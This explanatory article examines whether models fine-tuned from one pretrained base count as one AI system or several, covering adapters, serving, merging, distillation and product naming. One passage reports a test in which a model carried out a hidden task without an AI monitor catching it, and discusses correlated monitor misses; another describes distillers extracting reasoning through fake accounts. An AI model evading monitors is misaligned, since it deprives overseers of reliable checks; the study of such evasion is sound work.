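# When models fine-tuned from one pretrained model count as one AI system, and when as many

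## What is being counted, and why does the count matter?

Most AI products that work with language use a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Companies usually train one general model, at great expense, and then train copies of it further for particular uses, such as chatting, helping programmers or summarising medical records. The result is a family of related models. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree on whether such a family is one AI system or several, partly because they are counting different things.

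### Parameters, training and copies

Each model here is a neural network, a program that turns its input into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed pattern over many layers, and ends with a probability for every word (or piece of a word) that could come next. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. If *θ* is the full list of parameters and *x* is the text so far, the model computes *p*(next word | *x*; *θ*). Other software draws a word from those probabilities, adds it to *x*, and runs the calculation again. Two models with the same layout and the same *θ* are the same function, so they give the same probabilities for the same *x*, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The words may still differ because the draw is usually random.

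Training is the search for a good *θ*. The network's parameters start as random numbers. Training software feeds the network a passage, compares its probabilities with the word that actually came next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that word more likely. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest such run, over an enormous and mixed body of data, and it produces the pretrained model, or base. The prefix misled legal scholars at the meeting described in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023), who took "pre-training" to mean preparing data before any training began. The technologists there meant an early, general-purpose phase of training.

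Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained parameters *θ*, using a smaller set of examples or a reward for good answers. The new parameters are *θ* + *Δ*, where *Δ* is the change from the extra training. Developers sometimes store *Δ* separately, as a small "adapter". Commercial assistants go through both stages. The *System Card* (2026) for two Claude models from the AI company Anthropic describes pretraining followed by post-training and fine-tuning, which aimed to turn the model into an assistant that behaves in line with a published statement of values.

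Developers save the model's parameters many times during training, and each saved set is called a checkpoint, or snapshot. A checkpoint is one of the most clearly defined things in this subject. In its documentation for some earlier Claude models, Anthropic wrote the same snapshot's identifier differently on each of three platforms, but promised that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform and would not change.

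Abilities can also pass from one model to another without copying parameters. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The two models may come from separate pretraining runs and still behave much alike. Companies distil their own models to get cheaper ones, and outsiders distil other people's. *Made with Fable 5.1*, an Anthropic announcement from September 2026, describes distillers operating on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. One of their techniques was to extract the model's reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the reasoning transcript. Anthropic has now blocked this technique for new API accounts.

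### Models, instances and systems

Parameters do nothing until a computer loads them and runs the calculation. An instance is one such run, with its own context, which consists of the instructions, conversation, documents and search results it can draw on while it works. Thousands of instances can run on the same parameters *θ* at once. One may have a patient's file in its context and another a contract, and neither can access the other's material. In ordinary use, conversations do not change *θ*. When an instance ends, its context is lost unless other software has saved it.

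The number of instances can be large. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (put it into a form that a computer can check) with about 1,000 AI agents in 30 hours. An agent here is a model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps. A thousand agents are not a thousand different models, but a team of agents may run on more than one set of parameters. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Fable 5.2 can delegate simpler tasks to smaller models.

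An AI system is a model together with what surrounds it in use, such as standing instructions, tools, memory, filters and an interface. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, a dissertation on measuring machine learning reliably, also separates models from the systems developers embed them in, and treats pretraining, fine-tuning, deployment and generation as distinct stages of a supply chain. Statutes have their own definitions. What surrounds a model can affect its behaviour a good deal. When Anthropic tested its September 2026 model inside its own chat application, the application's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests without changing its parameters.

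### Two names for one set of parameters

Product names don't reliably match any of these units. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted people and organisations working in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's announcement described the two as the "same model, but with different levels of safeguards". The system card describes them more exactly, as two configurations "sharing identical model weights".

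The difference is in the systems around the weights. For cybersecurity, Anthropic screens Fable's traffic in two stages. First, a probe, a detector that works on the intermediate numbers in the model's calculation, checks all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to hacking. A separate language model trained as a classifier then examines the flagged traffic, and the two results together determine whether the exchange is blocked. On most interfaces, a flagged request then goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Research questions in the life sciences also go to Anthropic's Opus models. Someone using a window labelled "Fable 5.1" may therefore be reading a different model's output.

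Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic reported scores of 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. The gap has to come from the safeguards, or in part from chance variation between runs. The two products differ almost completely in cybersecurity, where the classifiers fired so consistently across Anthropic's capability tests that the company judged Fable 5.1's performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8 and published no separate results for Fable. An assessment of what the product can do in that field can therefore treat Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 as more or less the same system.

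Even the name "Mythos 5.1" did not always refer to a single checkpoint. Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" variant without safeguards, and gave outside evaluators iterations with harmlessness training, iterations without it, or both. Because training changes parameters, those iterations cannot all have had the same parameters.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, again describes the pair as "the same underlying model". A change in version number from 5.1 to 5.2 does not show whether a developer pretrained a new model or trained the old one a little further. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 side by side and recommends each for a kind of work. That is what a buyer needs, but such a list does not show which models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

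### One name for many models

Microsoft sells a product in which a single name covers many models. Foundry, its platform for running AI models from various makers, includes a "model router", which Microsoft describes as "packaged as a single Foundry model that you deploy". A customer's software sends it prompts as it would to any one model. The router is a language model trained by Microsoft, and for each prompt it selects another model to generate the answer, according to settings that the customer can adjust. Microsoft directs developers to the "model" field in the response to find out which model produced it.

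The version of 18 November 2025 had 18 models to choose from, and Microsoft names Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Grok models among them, which come from four different companies. So one name covers models that were never one model at any stage. Microsoft also replaces retired models, and a customer who has switched on automatic updates keeps the same address and code throughout. In principle, every set of parameters behind the name could change without the customer noticing.

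Microsoft counts the router in two ways. For deployment, it is one model with one rate limit. But some organisations restrict which publishers' models their staff may deploy. Microsoft warns that such a policy will block the deployment unless the approved list includes both Microsoft and the publisher of each model deployed for routing, such as Anthropic. An administrator who wants to control suppliers therefore has to consider each of those models separately.

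It is harder to say how well the router performs as a unit. InfoQ (2026) pointed out in August that a recent Microsoft announcement about it included no accuracy figures, cost comparison with a single model, or measure of the delay that model selection adds. Customers can measure all three with software that Microsoft has published, which also reports which models the router selects.

ChatGPT used to work in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described GPT-5 as a "unified system" with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them in real time, partly based on cues such as the phrase "think hard about this". OpenAI planned to merge these abilities into a single model later. In December 2025 it removed the automatic switching for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model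 to Cut Back on Costs*.

The label "GPT-6" in ChatGPT still covers two models, but now the user mostly chooses between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as of December 2026, GPT-6 Sol powers the settings from "Instant" to "Extra High" and GPT-6 Astra powers "Pro". OpenAI also says that asking for harder thought in the prompt no longer moves a Plus or Pro subscriber to a different thinking level. ChatGPT still switches models automatically in some cases. For example, a subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance drops to GPT-5.6. The names "Sol" and "Astra" don't show whether OpenAI made both models from one pretrained model.

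### Three purposes of counting

If names will not settle the count, it helps to ask what somebody wants the count for. Three purposes come up again and again.

One reason to count is to decide whether a single AI can do every job. Suppose a company fine-tunes one base model into three models, for legal work, nursing and accountancy. One person might say that a single AI has mastered three professions, and another that the company has three narrow AIs built from the same base. They may agree on every fact about how the company made the models, but disagree about whether a single AI must have all the abilities in one set of parameters, or whether it is enough that one base and one learning procedure can produce each specialist when someone needs it.

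Another purpose of counting is to predict whether models will fail together. People often have one model check another's work, and the check is less useful the more their mistakes coincide. Suppose each of two models misses a given kind of error with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The probability that both miss it is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 1 in 100, both models miss the error about once in 10,000 cases when *ρ* is 0, and about once in 200 when *ρ* is one half. When *ρ* is 1, both miss it once in 100 cases, and the second model catches nothing that the first one misses. People often use a count of models as a rough guide to *ρ*, and tend to assume it is low when they treat two models as separate.

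Companies already depend on such checks. Anthropic uses Opus 4.8 in its main offline monitoring of its models' behaviour. LinuxArena tests whether a model can carry out a hidden task without the monitor catching it. In that test, Mythos 5.1 had a stealth success rate of 22% against an Opus 4.8 monitor with extended reasoning off, and 13.9% with it on. We can't tell from those rates whether any relationship between the two Claude models contributed to the monitor's misses. A monitor from another company might have missed the same cases, so we would need to compare the two monitors to find out.

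The remaining purpose is to decide who owes legal duties. Regulators attach obligations to the "provider" of a "model", so they need to know what the model is and who provides it. For the European Economic Area, Anthropic names an Irish subsidiary as the provider of its general-purpose models. Some duties also depend on release dates. Under a European code of practice that it signed in July 2026, Anthropic had to add a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in the text, to the outputs of models released after 2 August 2026. Such a rule works only if people can tell a new model from a modified old one. If a software firm takes a model released in June and fine-tunes it in October for use in hospitals, someone has to decide whether a second model now exists, and whether its provider is the software firm or the company that pretrained the original.

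The same products can be counted differently for different purposes. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their parameters, so a flaw that training left in those parameters is present in both. An auditor looking for shared failures therefore has reason to count them as one system. A security officer deciding which staff may use which product has to count them as two.

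## What does fine-tuning change, and what is stored and run afterwards?

Suppose a company has a pretrained model with parameters *θ*₀ and wants a model for job *i*, such as drafting contracts. Its training software loads a copy of *θ*₀ and adjusts it in small steps, as in pretraining, over hundreds or thousands of batches of examples from that job. The company then saves the final parameters, *θ*ᵢ = *θ*₀ + *Δ*ᵢ, where *Δ*ᵢ is the sum of all the steps. *θ*₀ is still on disk, and the company can start from it again to make a model for nursing or accountancy.

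The kind of training determines what counts as an improvement. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples include finished answers, and the software makes each word of those answers more probable given the input and the preceding words, as in pretraining. For an input *x* and an answer *y*, it reduces −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁; *θ*), summed over the words of the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and a scoring program gives each one a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer to an arithmetic problem and 0 for a wrong one. The software then makes the rewarded answers more probable.

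Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. It produces a file as large as the base model's, and training needs a lot of memory because the software temporarily keeps several extra numbers for each parameter. In *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines estimate that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

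### Low-rank adapters

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. A matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns turns a list *x* of *k* numbers into a list *Wx* of *d* numbers. In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves *W* as it is and learns the change to it as the product of two much thinner matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

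Here *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is the rank of the adapter. *A* reduces the input to *r* numbers and *B* expands them to *d* numbers, so the adapter's output depends on only *r* features of the input.

Training now finds *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *d* × *k*. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or 0.78% as many. The usual definition, set out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), also multiplies *BA* by a fixed scaling factor, *α*/*r*. *B* normally starts as all zeros, so before the first training step *W*′ equals *W* and the new model is an exact copy of the base.

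In exchange for this saving, *BA* can only be a table of rank 16 or less, whereas a full *Δ* can be any table of 16.8 million numbers. Experiments are needed to find out whether this restriction makes the fine-tuned model perform worse.

### When a small adapter is enough

Thinking Machines compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, searching for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every case. For supervised fine-tuning, they used one instruction-following dataset and one reasoning dataset. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning and ended at about the same error. Low-rank adapters did too at first, but then learned more slowly, apparently because they had run out of capacity. Adapters also did worse than full fine-tuning with large batches, and raising the rank did not help.

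Results also depended on which matrices had adapters. A language model's layers contain attention matrices, which move information between words, and other matrices that process each word separately. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters with 0.25 billion parameters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters with 0.24 billion on the other matrices. When such details are right, LoRA takes about 67% as much computation as full fine-tuning, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments.

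In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines found that adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, did as well as full fine-tuning, within the noise of such runs. They had expected this from a rough estimate of how much information the training supplies. In one experiment the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. If each attempt yields one bit, right or wrong, the whole run supplies about 320,000 bits, far fewer than the 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B. A supervised example supplies much more information than one of these attempts, because the model learns from every word of the answer.

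Even a rank-1 adapter needs a few thousand numbers per matrix. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much smaller kind, TinyLoRA. For each matrix, TinyLoRA takes the few directions in which *W* acts most strongly, combines them according to fixed random patterns, and trains only the strength of each pattern. Many matrices can share the same strengths, so a handful of numbers can adjust the whole network. With 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised training of 13 numbers reached 83%.

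How much of the 91% is a gain is less clear than the headline suggests. The text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but the results table gives 88.2%, and 76.0% for a smaller model of the same family. So the improvement on GSM8K was about 15 points or about 3. The same table has harder tests that leave more room. Averaged over six sets of problems, the untrained model scored 40.3, the model with 13 trained parameters 50.1, and full fine-tuning 55.2, so the 13 parameters brought about two thirds of the available gain. (Morris and colleagues took the first and last of those figures from an earlier paper, so the comparison is not perfectly like for like.)

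These results are all in mathematics, where Qwen models seem unusually easy to improve, perhaps because their pretraining included similar problems. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris and colleagues offer one theory, that the base model already had the knowledge and training only had to change the style of its answers, for instance by making them longer. An update of 26 bytes is too small to store a body of new case law.

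Adjusting the 13 numbers changes many more than 13 of the model's parameters, because each number affects a great many entries of *W* at once. The finished model may differ from the base in most of its adapted matrices. The 26 bytes are the additional information that someone who already has the base and the fixed patterns would need to rebuild the variant.

### How many parameters move, and how far

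Full fine-tuning can change any of a model's parameters, but it may leave many of them as they were. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning for over 8,000 steps, 86.0% were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of parameters unchanged.

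They then repeated two training runs, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time. Each restricted run produced a model that scored as well as the original or better on tests. At least 90% of its parameters matched those of the model from the original run within a strict tolerance, and all of them matched within a tolerance ten times looser.

Many parameters stay the same during fine-tuning partly because of how computers store numbers. Most models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A parameter near 0.02 can change only in increments of about 0.00012. At a learning rate of one millionth, a training step shifts it by about a millionth, so the stored number changes only after the shifts from some 60 steps in the same direction have added up. Training software therefore often keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy, in which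 the small shifts accumulate, and rounds it to 16 bits to run the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct went through reinforcement learning with such a copy, more than 99.4% of the rounded parameters stayed the same from one step to the next.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted the unchanged parameters again with a test that accounts for the number format. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which is too lenient for very small parameters. On the stricter test, and on partly different and newer models, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the parameters unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. Reinforcement learning still changed a smaller share of parameters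 than supervised fine-tuning, but it does not always leave most of them unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate enough for the shifts to register, most of the parameters that had seemed unchanged now changed.

They found something else that bears on families of models. They compared five checkpoints that developers had made from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with different data and, in some cases, different algorithms. In the layer that Zhu and colleagues examined most closely, the sets of changed parameters overlapped by 55% to 60%, where chance alone would give 37% to 47%. The base partly determines where its descendants will differ from it. (Two models can of course change the same parameter in opposite directions.)

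Training methods differ in how far they move a model's parameters, which a count of changed parameters doesn't show. In the single-author preprint *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) treated *Δ* and *θ*₀ as vectors and measured the length of *Δ* as a percentage of the length of *θ*₀. Two stretches of pretraining moved Olmo-3-7B, an open model, by 37% to 38%. Supervised fine-tuning moved models by about 15%. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, each moved them by roughly 0.1%.

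Yet the smallest changes had the largest effects for their size. Shiromani compared how much each *Δ* shifted the next-word probabilities with the shift from a random change of equal size. Supervised fine-tuning had about 5 times the effect of a random change, reinforcement learning about 400 to 1,500 times, and DPO between 378 and 22,570 times. The stretches of pretraining had about the same effect as a random change. A rule such as "a new model begins when more than 1% of the parameters' size has changed" would therefore miss much of the training that gives an assistant its behaviour.

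Equally good models can also have quite different *Δ*s. The changes that Mukherjee and colleagues examined had over 99% of the highest possible rank, though rounding the entries individually may account for some of that. The adapters in the Thinking Machines experiments had rank 1 and still did as well on mathematics as full fine-tuning. A rank-1 matrix can't equal one of nearly full rank. Repeating a recipe doesn't guarantee the same parameters either. Shiromani twice re-ran a published DPO stage from its published starting point, with the data in a different order each time. The resulting models' distances from the start were within 1% of the original's, but models equally far from the start can have different parameters.

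### Many adapters on one server

Adapters also let a server load the base model once and answer requests for many variants at the same time. With full fine-tuning, a server running a hundred variants must either hold a hundred full sets of parameters in memory or spend a long time swapping one set for another.

People who write about such servers usually put the input *x* on the left, as a row of numbers, which reverses the order of the two thin matrices. The output of an adapted layer is then

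*y* = *xW* + *xAB*

When thirty requests arrive for a dozen different adapters, the server stacks their inputs into a batch and multiplies them all by *W* in one operation. For each request, it then looks up the right *A* and *B*, computes *xAB*, and adds the result to that request's row. It does this in every adapted layer, for every word it generates. Batching saves time because fetching *W* from memory takes much longer than multiplying by it, and the server fetches it once for all thirty requests. Each request uses only its own adapter, but requests can slow each other down. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, found that sharing a server with a rank-128 adapter raised the 95th percentile of the wait for the first word by 84% for users of a rank-8 adapter. This happened because the software sizes its calculations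 for the largest adapter in the batch.

An adapter's size depends on the design of the base model. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.05 GB for a rank-64 adapter to Llama3 70B, which itself takes up 140 GB. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, only a few of which process any given word. An adapter for such a model may need a pair of thin matrices for every expert. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each layer and takes up 60 GB, a rank-64 adapter takes up 6.18 GB, more than a tenth of the size of the base. Only 16 such adapters fit into 100 GB, so requests queue while the server makes room.

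Chen and colleagues' remedy is to keep the adapters on separate machines from the base model. At each mixture-of-experts layer, the base machines send their intermediate numbers to a "LoRA server", which computes the adapters' part and sends it back while the base machines compute theirs. On a cluster of four machines with four Nvidia chips each, this raised the rate of requests that the system could serve within strict time limits by a factor of 3.05. (The abstract calls that figure an average and the introduction calls it an upper bound, so it is safer to treat it as an upper bound.) The share of adapters that met the time limits improved by 54.0%. No single machine holds the fine-tuned model that a customer is using, because the two groups of machines each compute part of it and the parts are added layer by layer.

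Software on small devices can also choose the adapter automatically. *EdgeLoRA* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for hardware such as the Raspberry Pi that handled two to four times as many requests as the standard software, llama.cpp. If the user names no adapter, the system scores the available ones for the prompt and uses the best of the top few that is already in memory. It loads another only if none of the top few is in memory. The same question can therefore go to different fine-tuned models at different times, depending on which adapters earlier requests left in memory.

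### One model, two ways to store it

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 GB, so a hundred fully fine-tuned variants take up 14,000 GB. If each variant is an adapter with 0.5% as many parameters as the base, it takes up 0.7 GB, and the base and the hundred adapters together take up 140 + 100 × 0.7 = 210 GB. With the 1.05 GB adapters that Chen and colleagues list, the total would be 245 GB.

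Those figures don't determine whether there are a hundred models or one model with a hundred adapters, because the two forms are interchangeable. Since *Wx* + *BAx* = (*W* + *BA*)*x* for every input *x*, an engineer can multiply out *BA*, add it to *W*, save the result as a full-size file, and delete the adapter. The merged model needs no extra calculation when it runs, and as Shen and colleagues note, a server can subtract the adapter to get back to the base.

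Only rounding makes the equation inexact. The parameter near 0.02, for example, can change only in steps of 0.00012. If the adapter contributes 0.00005 to it, that contribution may be lost when the engineer saves the merged file in 16 bits, though it would have counted while the adapter was separate. Morris and colleagues had to deal with this mismatch because their software generated answers with merged parameters but used the separate adapter for the training calculation. They measured the difference between the two sets of word probabilities and found it negligible in their set-up. The difference could be larger with a very small adapter or a coarser number format, so anyone who needs identical outputs would need to test for them.

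The conversion works in the other direction too. A fully fine-tuned model is the base plus *Δ*, so anyone with both files can subtract the base and store only the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues counted 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's parameters as unchanged from the base, so the difference would be mostly zeros and would compress well. How a company stores a model therefore doesn't show how the company trained it.

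Companies have good reasons to merge some adapters into the base model and keep others separate. Jaiswal and colleagues studied a week of records from October 2025 at a large provider, which they call Company X. It had over a thousand adapters in use, and for one of its base models the five most popular accounted for more than 70% of requests. They point out that a provider can merge the most popular adapters into the base and give them their own servers, while the many that each get well under 1% of requests continue to share a base. Suppose an operator has one base model in memory with a thousand adapters, and merges the five most popular into separate copies of the base. It now has six full-size sets of parameters and 995 adapters. If we counted each full set of parameters as a model, the operator would have gone from one model to six without training anything and without any customer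 getting a noticeably different answer.

Counting adapters is no better, because an adapter can't answer a question by itself, and its effect depends on the *W* to which the server adds it. The choice of storage also has practical consequences. If a hundred variants share one stored base file and someone damages or replaces it, all hundred change or fail, whereas variants stored as merged files would go on working as before.

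## Can many fine-tuned models be turned back into one?

An engineer can add an adapter to its base and get one full-size model for one job. It is harder to put the changes for several jobs into the same parameters, so that a single model can draft contracts, answer nurses' questions and keep accounts. If a company could do this without losing performance, it could turn a family of models into one at any time, and the number of models it stored would matter much less.

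### Adding the changes together

Researchers who merge models call *Δ*ᵢ, the change from fine-tuning for job *i*, a task vector, and write it *τ*ᵢ = *θ*ᵢ − *θ*₀. To merge *K* models, software adds up their task vectors, multiplies the sum by a number *λ*, and adds the result to the base:

*θ*(merged) = *θ*₀ + *λ*(*τ*₁ + *τ*₂ + … + *τ*ₖ), with *k* = *K*

With a single task vector and *λ* = 1, this gives back the fine-tuned model. With *K* task vectors and *λ* = 1/*K*, it gives the plain average of the *K* fine-tuned models. The merged model is the same size as the base, and merging needs no training.

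Suppose a model has only two parameters, *θ*₀ = (2, 5). Legal training raises the first parameter to 3, so its task vector is (1, 0). Nursing training lowers the second to 4, so its task vector is (0, −1). With *λ* = 1, the merged model is (3, 4), which contains both changes in full. If accountancy training lowers the first parameter to 1, its task vector is (−1, 0). The legal and accountancy vectors add up to (0, 0), so merging those two models produces the base model for any value of *λ*, and both skills are lost. This is the extreme case of what researchers call interference.

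Real task vectors have billions of entries and usually conflict in some of them. A popular method, TIES, deletes the small entries of each task vector. Where the remaining entries for a parameter have opposite signs, it keeps the sign with the larger total and ignores the entries that disagree. If the legal change were +1 and the accountancy change −0.6, TIES would keep +1, which would preserve the legal skill but weaken the accountancy one. Another method, DARE, deletes entries at random, so two vectors change fewer of the same parameters, and scales up the remaining entries to compensate.

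Even the legal and nursing models might not combine as well as the arithmetic suggests, because a network multiplies its parameters together over many layers. Suppose the output for some input is the product of the two parameters. The legal model gives 15, the nursing model gives 8, and the merged model gives 12, which matches neither. Adding parameters works only if their effects on the calculation roughly add up too. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) argues that they often do when the models share a pretrained base, because the intermediate numbers in a model with two task vectors are close to the sum of those in two models with one task vector each.

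### Why a shared base helps

Two models *θ*ₐ and *θ*ᵦ with the same layout are points in a space with billions of dimensions. The straight line between them consists of the models (1 − *t*)*θ*ₐ + *tθ*ᵦ for *t* from 0 to 1, and the plain average of the two is its midpoint. Averaging is safe if tests show that the error stays low along the whole line.

The toy model, which multiplies its two weights, shows why averaging two models' weights may not produce a good model. Suppose the correct output is 10. Then (2, 5) and (5, 2) are both perfect models, but their midpoint, (3.5, 3.5), gives 12.25. Two models fine-tuned a little from (2, 5), such as (2.1, 4.8) and (1.9, 5.2), give 10.08 and 9.88, and their midpoint gives exactly 10.

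Large networks have an enormous number of such equivalent arrangements. Anyone can swap two units in the same layer, along with their connections, and the network still computes the same function. Independent training runs start from different random numbers and end up with their units in different orders, so an average mixes units that have nothing to do with each other. Fine-tuned models inherit their order from the base. (Researchers have had some success with independently trained networks by reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging.)

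In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues used the name "linear mode connectivity" for low error all along the line between two networks' weights. They trained copies of a network on the same data in different orders, and found that copies of their larger image-recognition networks had this property only if they had shared the early part of training. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues applied this in *Model soups* (2022). They averaged the weights of models they had fine-tuned for the same task with different settings, and the average was often more accurate than the best of those models. Later that year, *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, by Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues, extended the idea to different tasks. It introduced task vectors, which are the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Adding several task vectors to the pretrained model gave a model that could do all the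 tasks, sometimes better than models fine-tuned for each one.

### How many models can be merged, and what is lost

The largest set of experiments comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, who made 10,866 merged models from bases of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each size they trained nine specialists, in five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming. They then merged different selections of *k* specialists and measured the average loss over all nine fields, where loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct next word. The results closely followed

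*L*(*k*) = *L*∞ + *A*/(*k* + *b*)

where *L*∞, *A* and *b* are constants for a given size of base. Five specialists brought about 85% of the improvement that all nine brought, and six brought 90%. Merging also worked better in larger models: with nine specialists, the average loss was 0.739 for the smallest base and 0.430 for the one with 32 billion parameters. By about eight specialists, the choice of merging method made a difference of no more than about 2%. In a further test on a Llama model, Wang and colleagues went up to 16 fields, including Japanese and medicine, and found the same curve.

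The curve compares merged models with other merged models, not with each specialist in its own field, so it doesn't show that merging nine models loses almost nothing. Wang and colleagues' derivation of the formula suggests why this matters. They give the specialists equal weights with a fixed total, so each task vector gets 1/*k* of that total. As *k* grows, the merged model approaches the base plus a fixed multiple of the average task vector, and *L*∞ is roughly the loss of that model. Changes that all the specialists share survive at full strength, while a change that only one specialist made shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*.

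Two papers from November 2026 compare merged models with the specialists, and their results differ widely. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, trained five specialists from one model that processes text and images, for work such as reading documents and finding the right button on a screen. The base model averaged 58.1 points over the five fields, and taking the best specialist in each field gave an average of 70.9. A merge with equal weights reached 67.6, which closes 74% of the gap without further training. Some of that gain came from the document specialist, which had already trained on data from several fields and averaged 68.4 on its own, more than the merge.

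*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, reports much weaker results from merging six specialists. Their common starting model averaged 70.10 and the specialists averaged 73.67 in their own fields, a gain of 3.57 points. Plain averaging recovered 24.1% of that gain and TIES recovered 42.3%. Because the gain is so small, small differences in score look large as percentages. But the plain average scored below the starting model in two of the six fields, general reasoning and business tasks that required tools, so someone who needed those skills would have been better off not merging.

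Liang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how far their specialists' parameters had moved from the starting model's. Their specialists had gone through large-scale supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, while most earlier studies used only reinforcement learning, which Shiromani found moves parameters much less than supervised fine-tuning does. Liang and colleagues also tested models along the line from the starting model to each specialist. In business understanding, most of the gain came close to the starting model. In general reasoning and tool use, the models gained little or got worse until their parameters were near the specialist's. An average of the starting model and six specialists includes only a seventh of each specialist's change, which is enough for business understanding but too little for the other two skills. Distance is probably not the whole explanation,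 since Chang and colleagues' specialists had also been through supervised fine-tuning and merged well.

Longer training can make models harder to merge. In the language experiments of *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), specialist models averaged 78.2% accuracy after 256 training steps and 81.9% after 2,048. Yet every merging method did worse with the specialists trained for longer, by at least 2.4%. The same pattern held for models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. A company that wants to merge its models later may therefore have to stop training them before they perform their best.

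### Training one model on the specialists' answers

A developer can also train one model on text that the specialists write, without using their parameters. DeepSeek did this for the model described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It made one specialist each for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general work with tools, programming with tools and searching with tools, and it also covered writing and general questions. DeepSeek trained every specialist from the same pretrained DeepSeek-V3.2 checkpoint, using large-scale reinforcement learning. The specialists then generated data in their own fields, which DeepSeek used to train the final model.

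According to DeepSeek, models trained on this data were only slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks effectively removed the difference. The final model gets its skills from the specialists without averaging their parameters. They aren't its ancestors in the usual sense, so its lineage is harder to trace. DeepSeek also trained a separate variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, on reasoning data alone and with a weaker penalty for long answers, so it still saw some use for a specialist.

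Most of the 2026 reports use a more direct form of distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answer to, say, a programming question. At each word, the programming specialist computes its probabilities *q* for the next word given what the student has written so far, and the training software adjusts the student's probabilities *p* to reduce

Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)]

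summed over every possible next word *v*. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The advantage over a fixed set of good answers is that the student gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes. A perfect answer gives it no practice at recovering from a bad third line.

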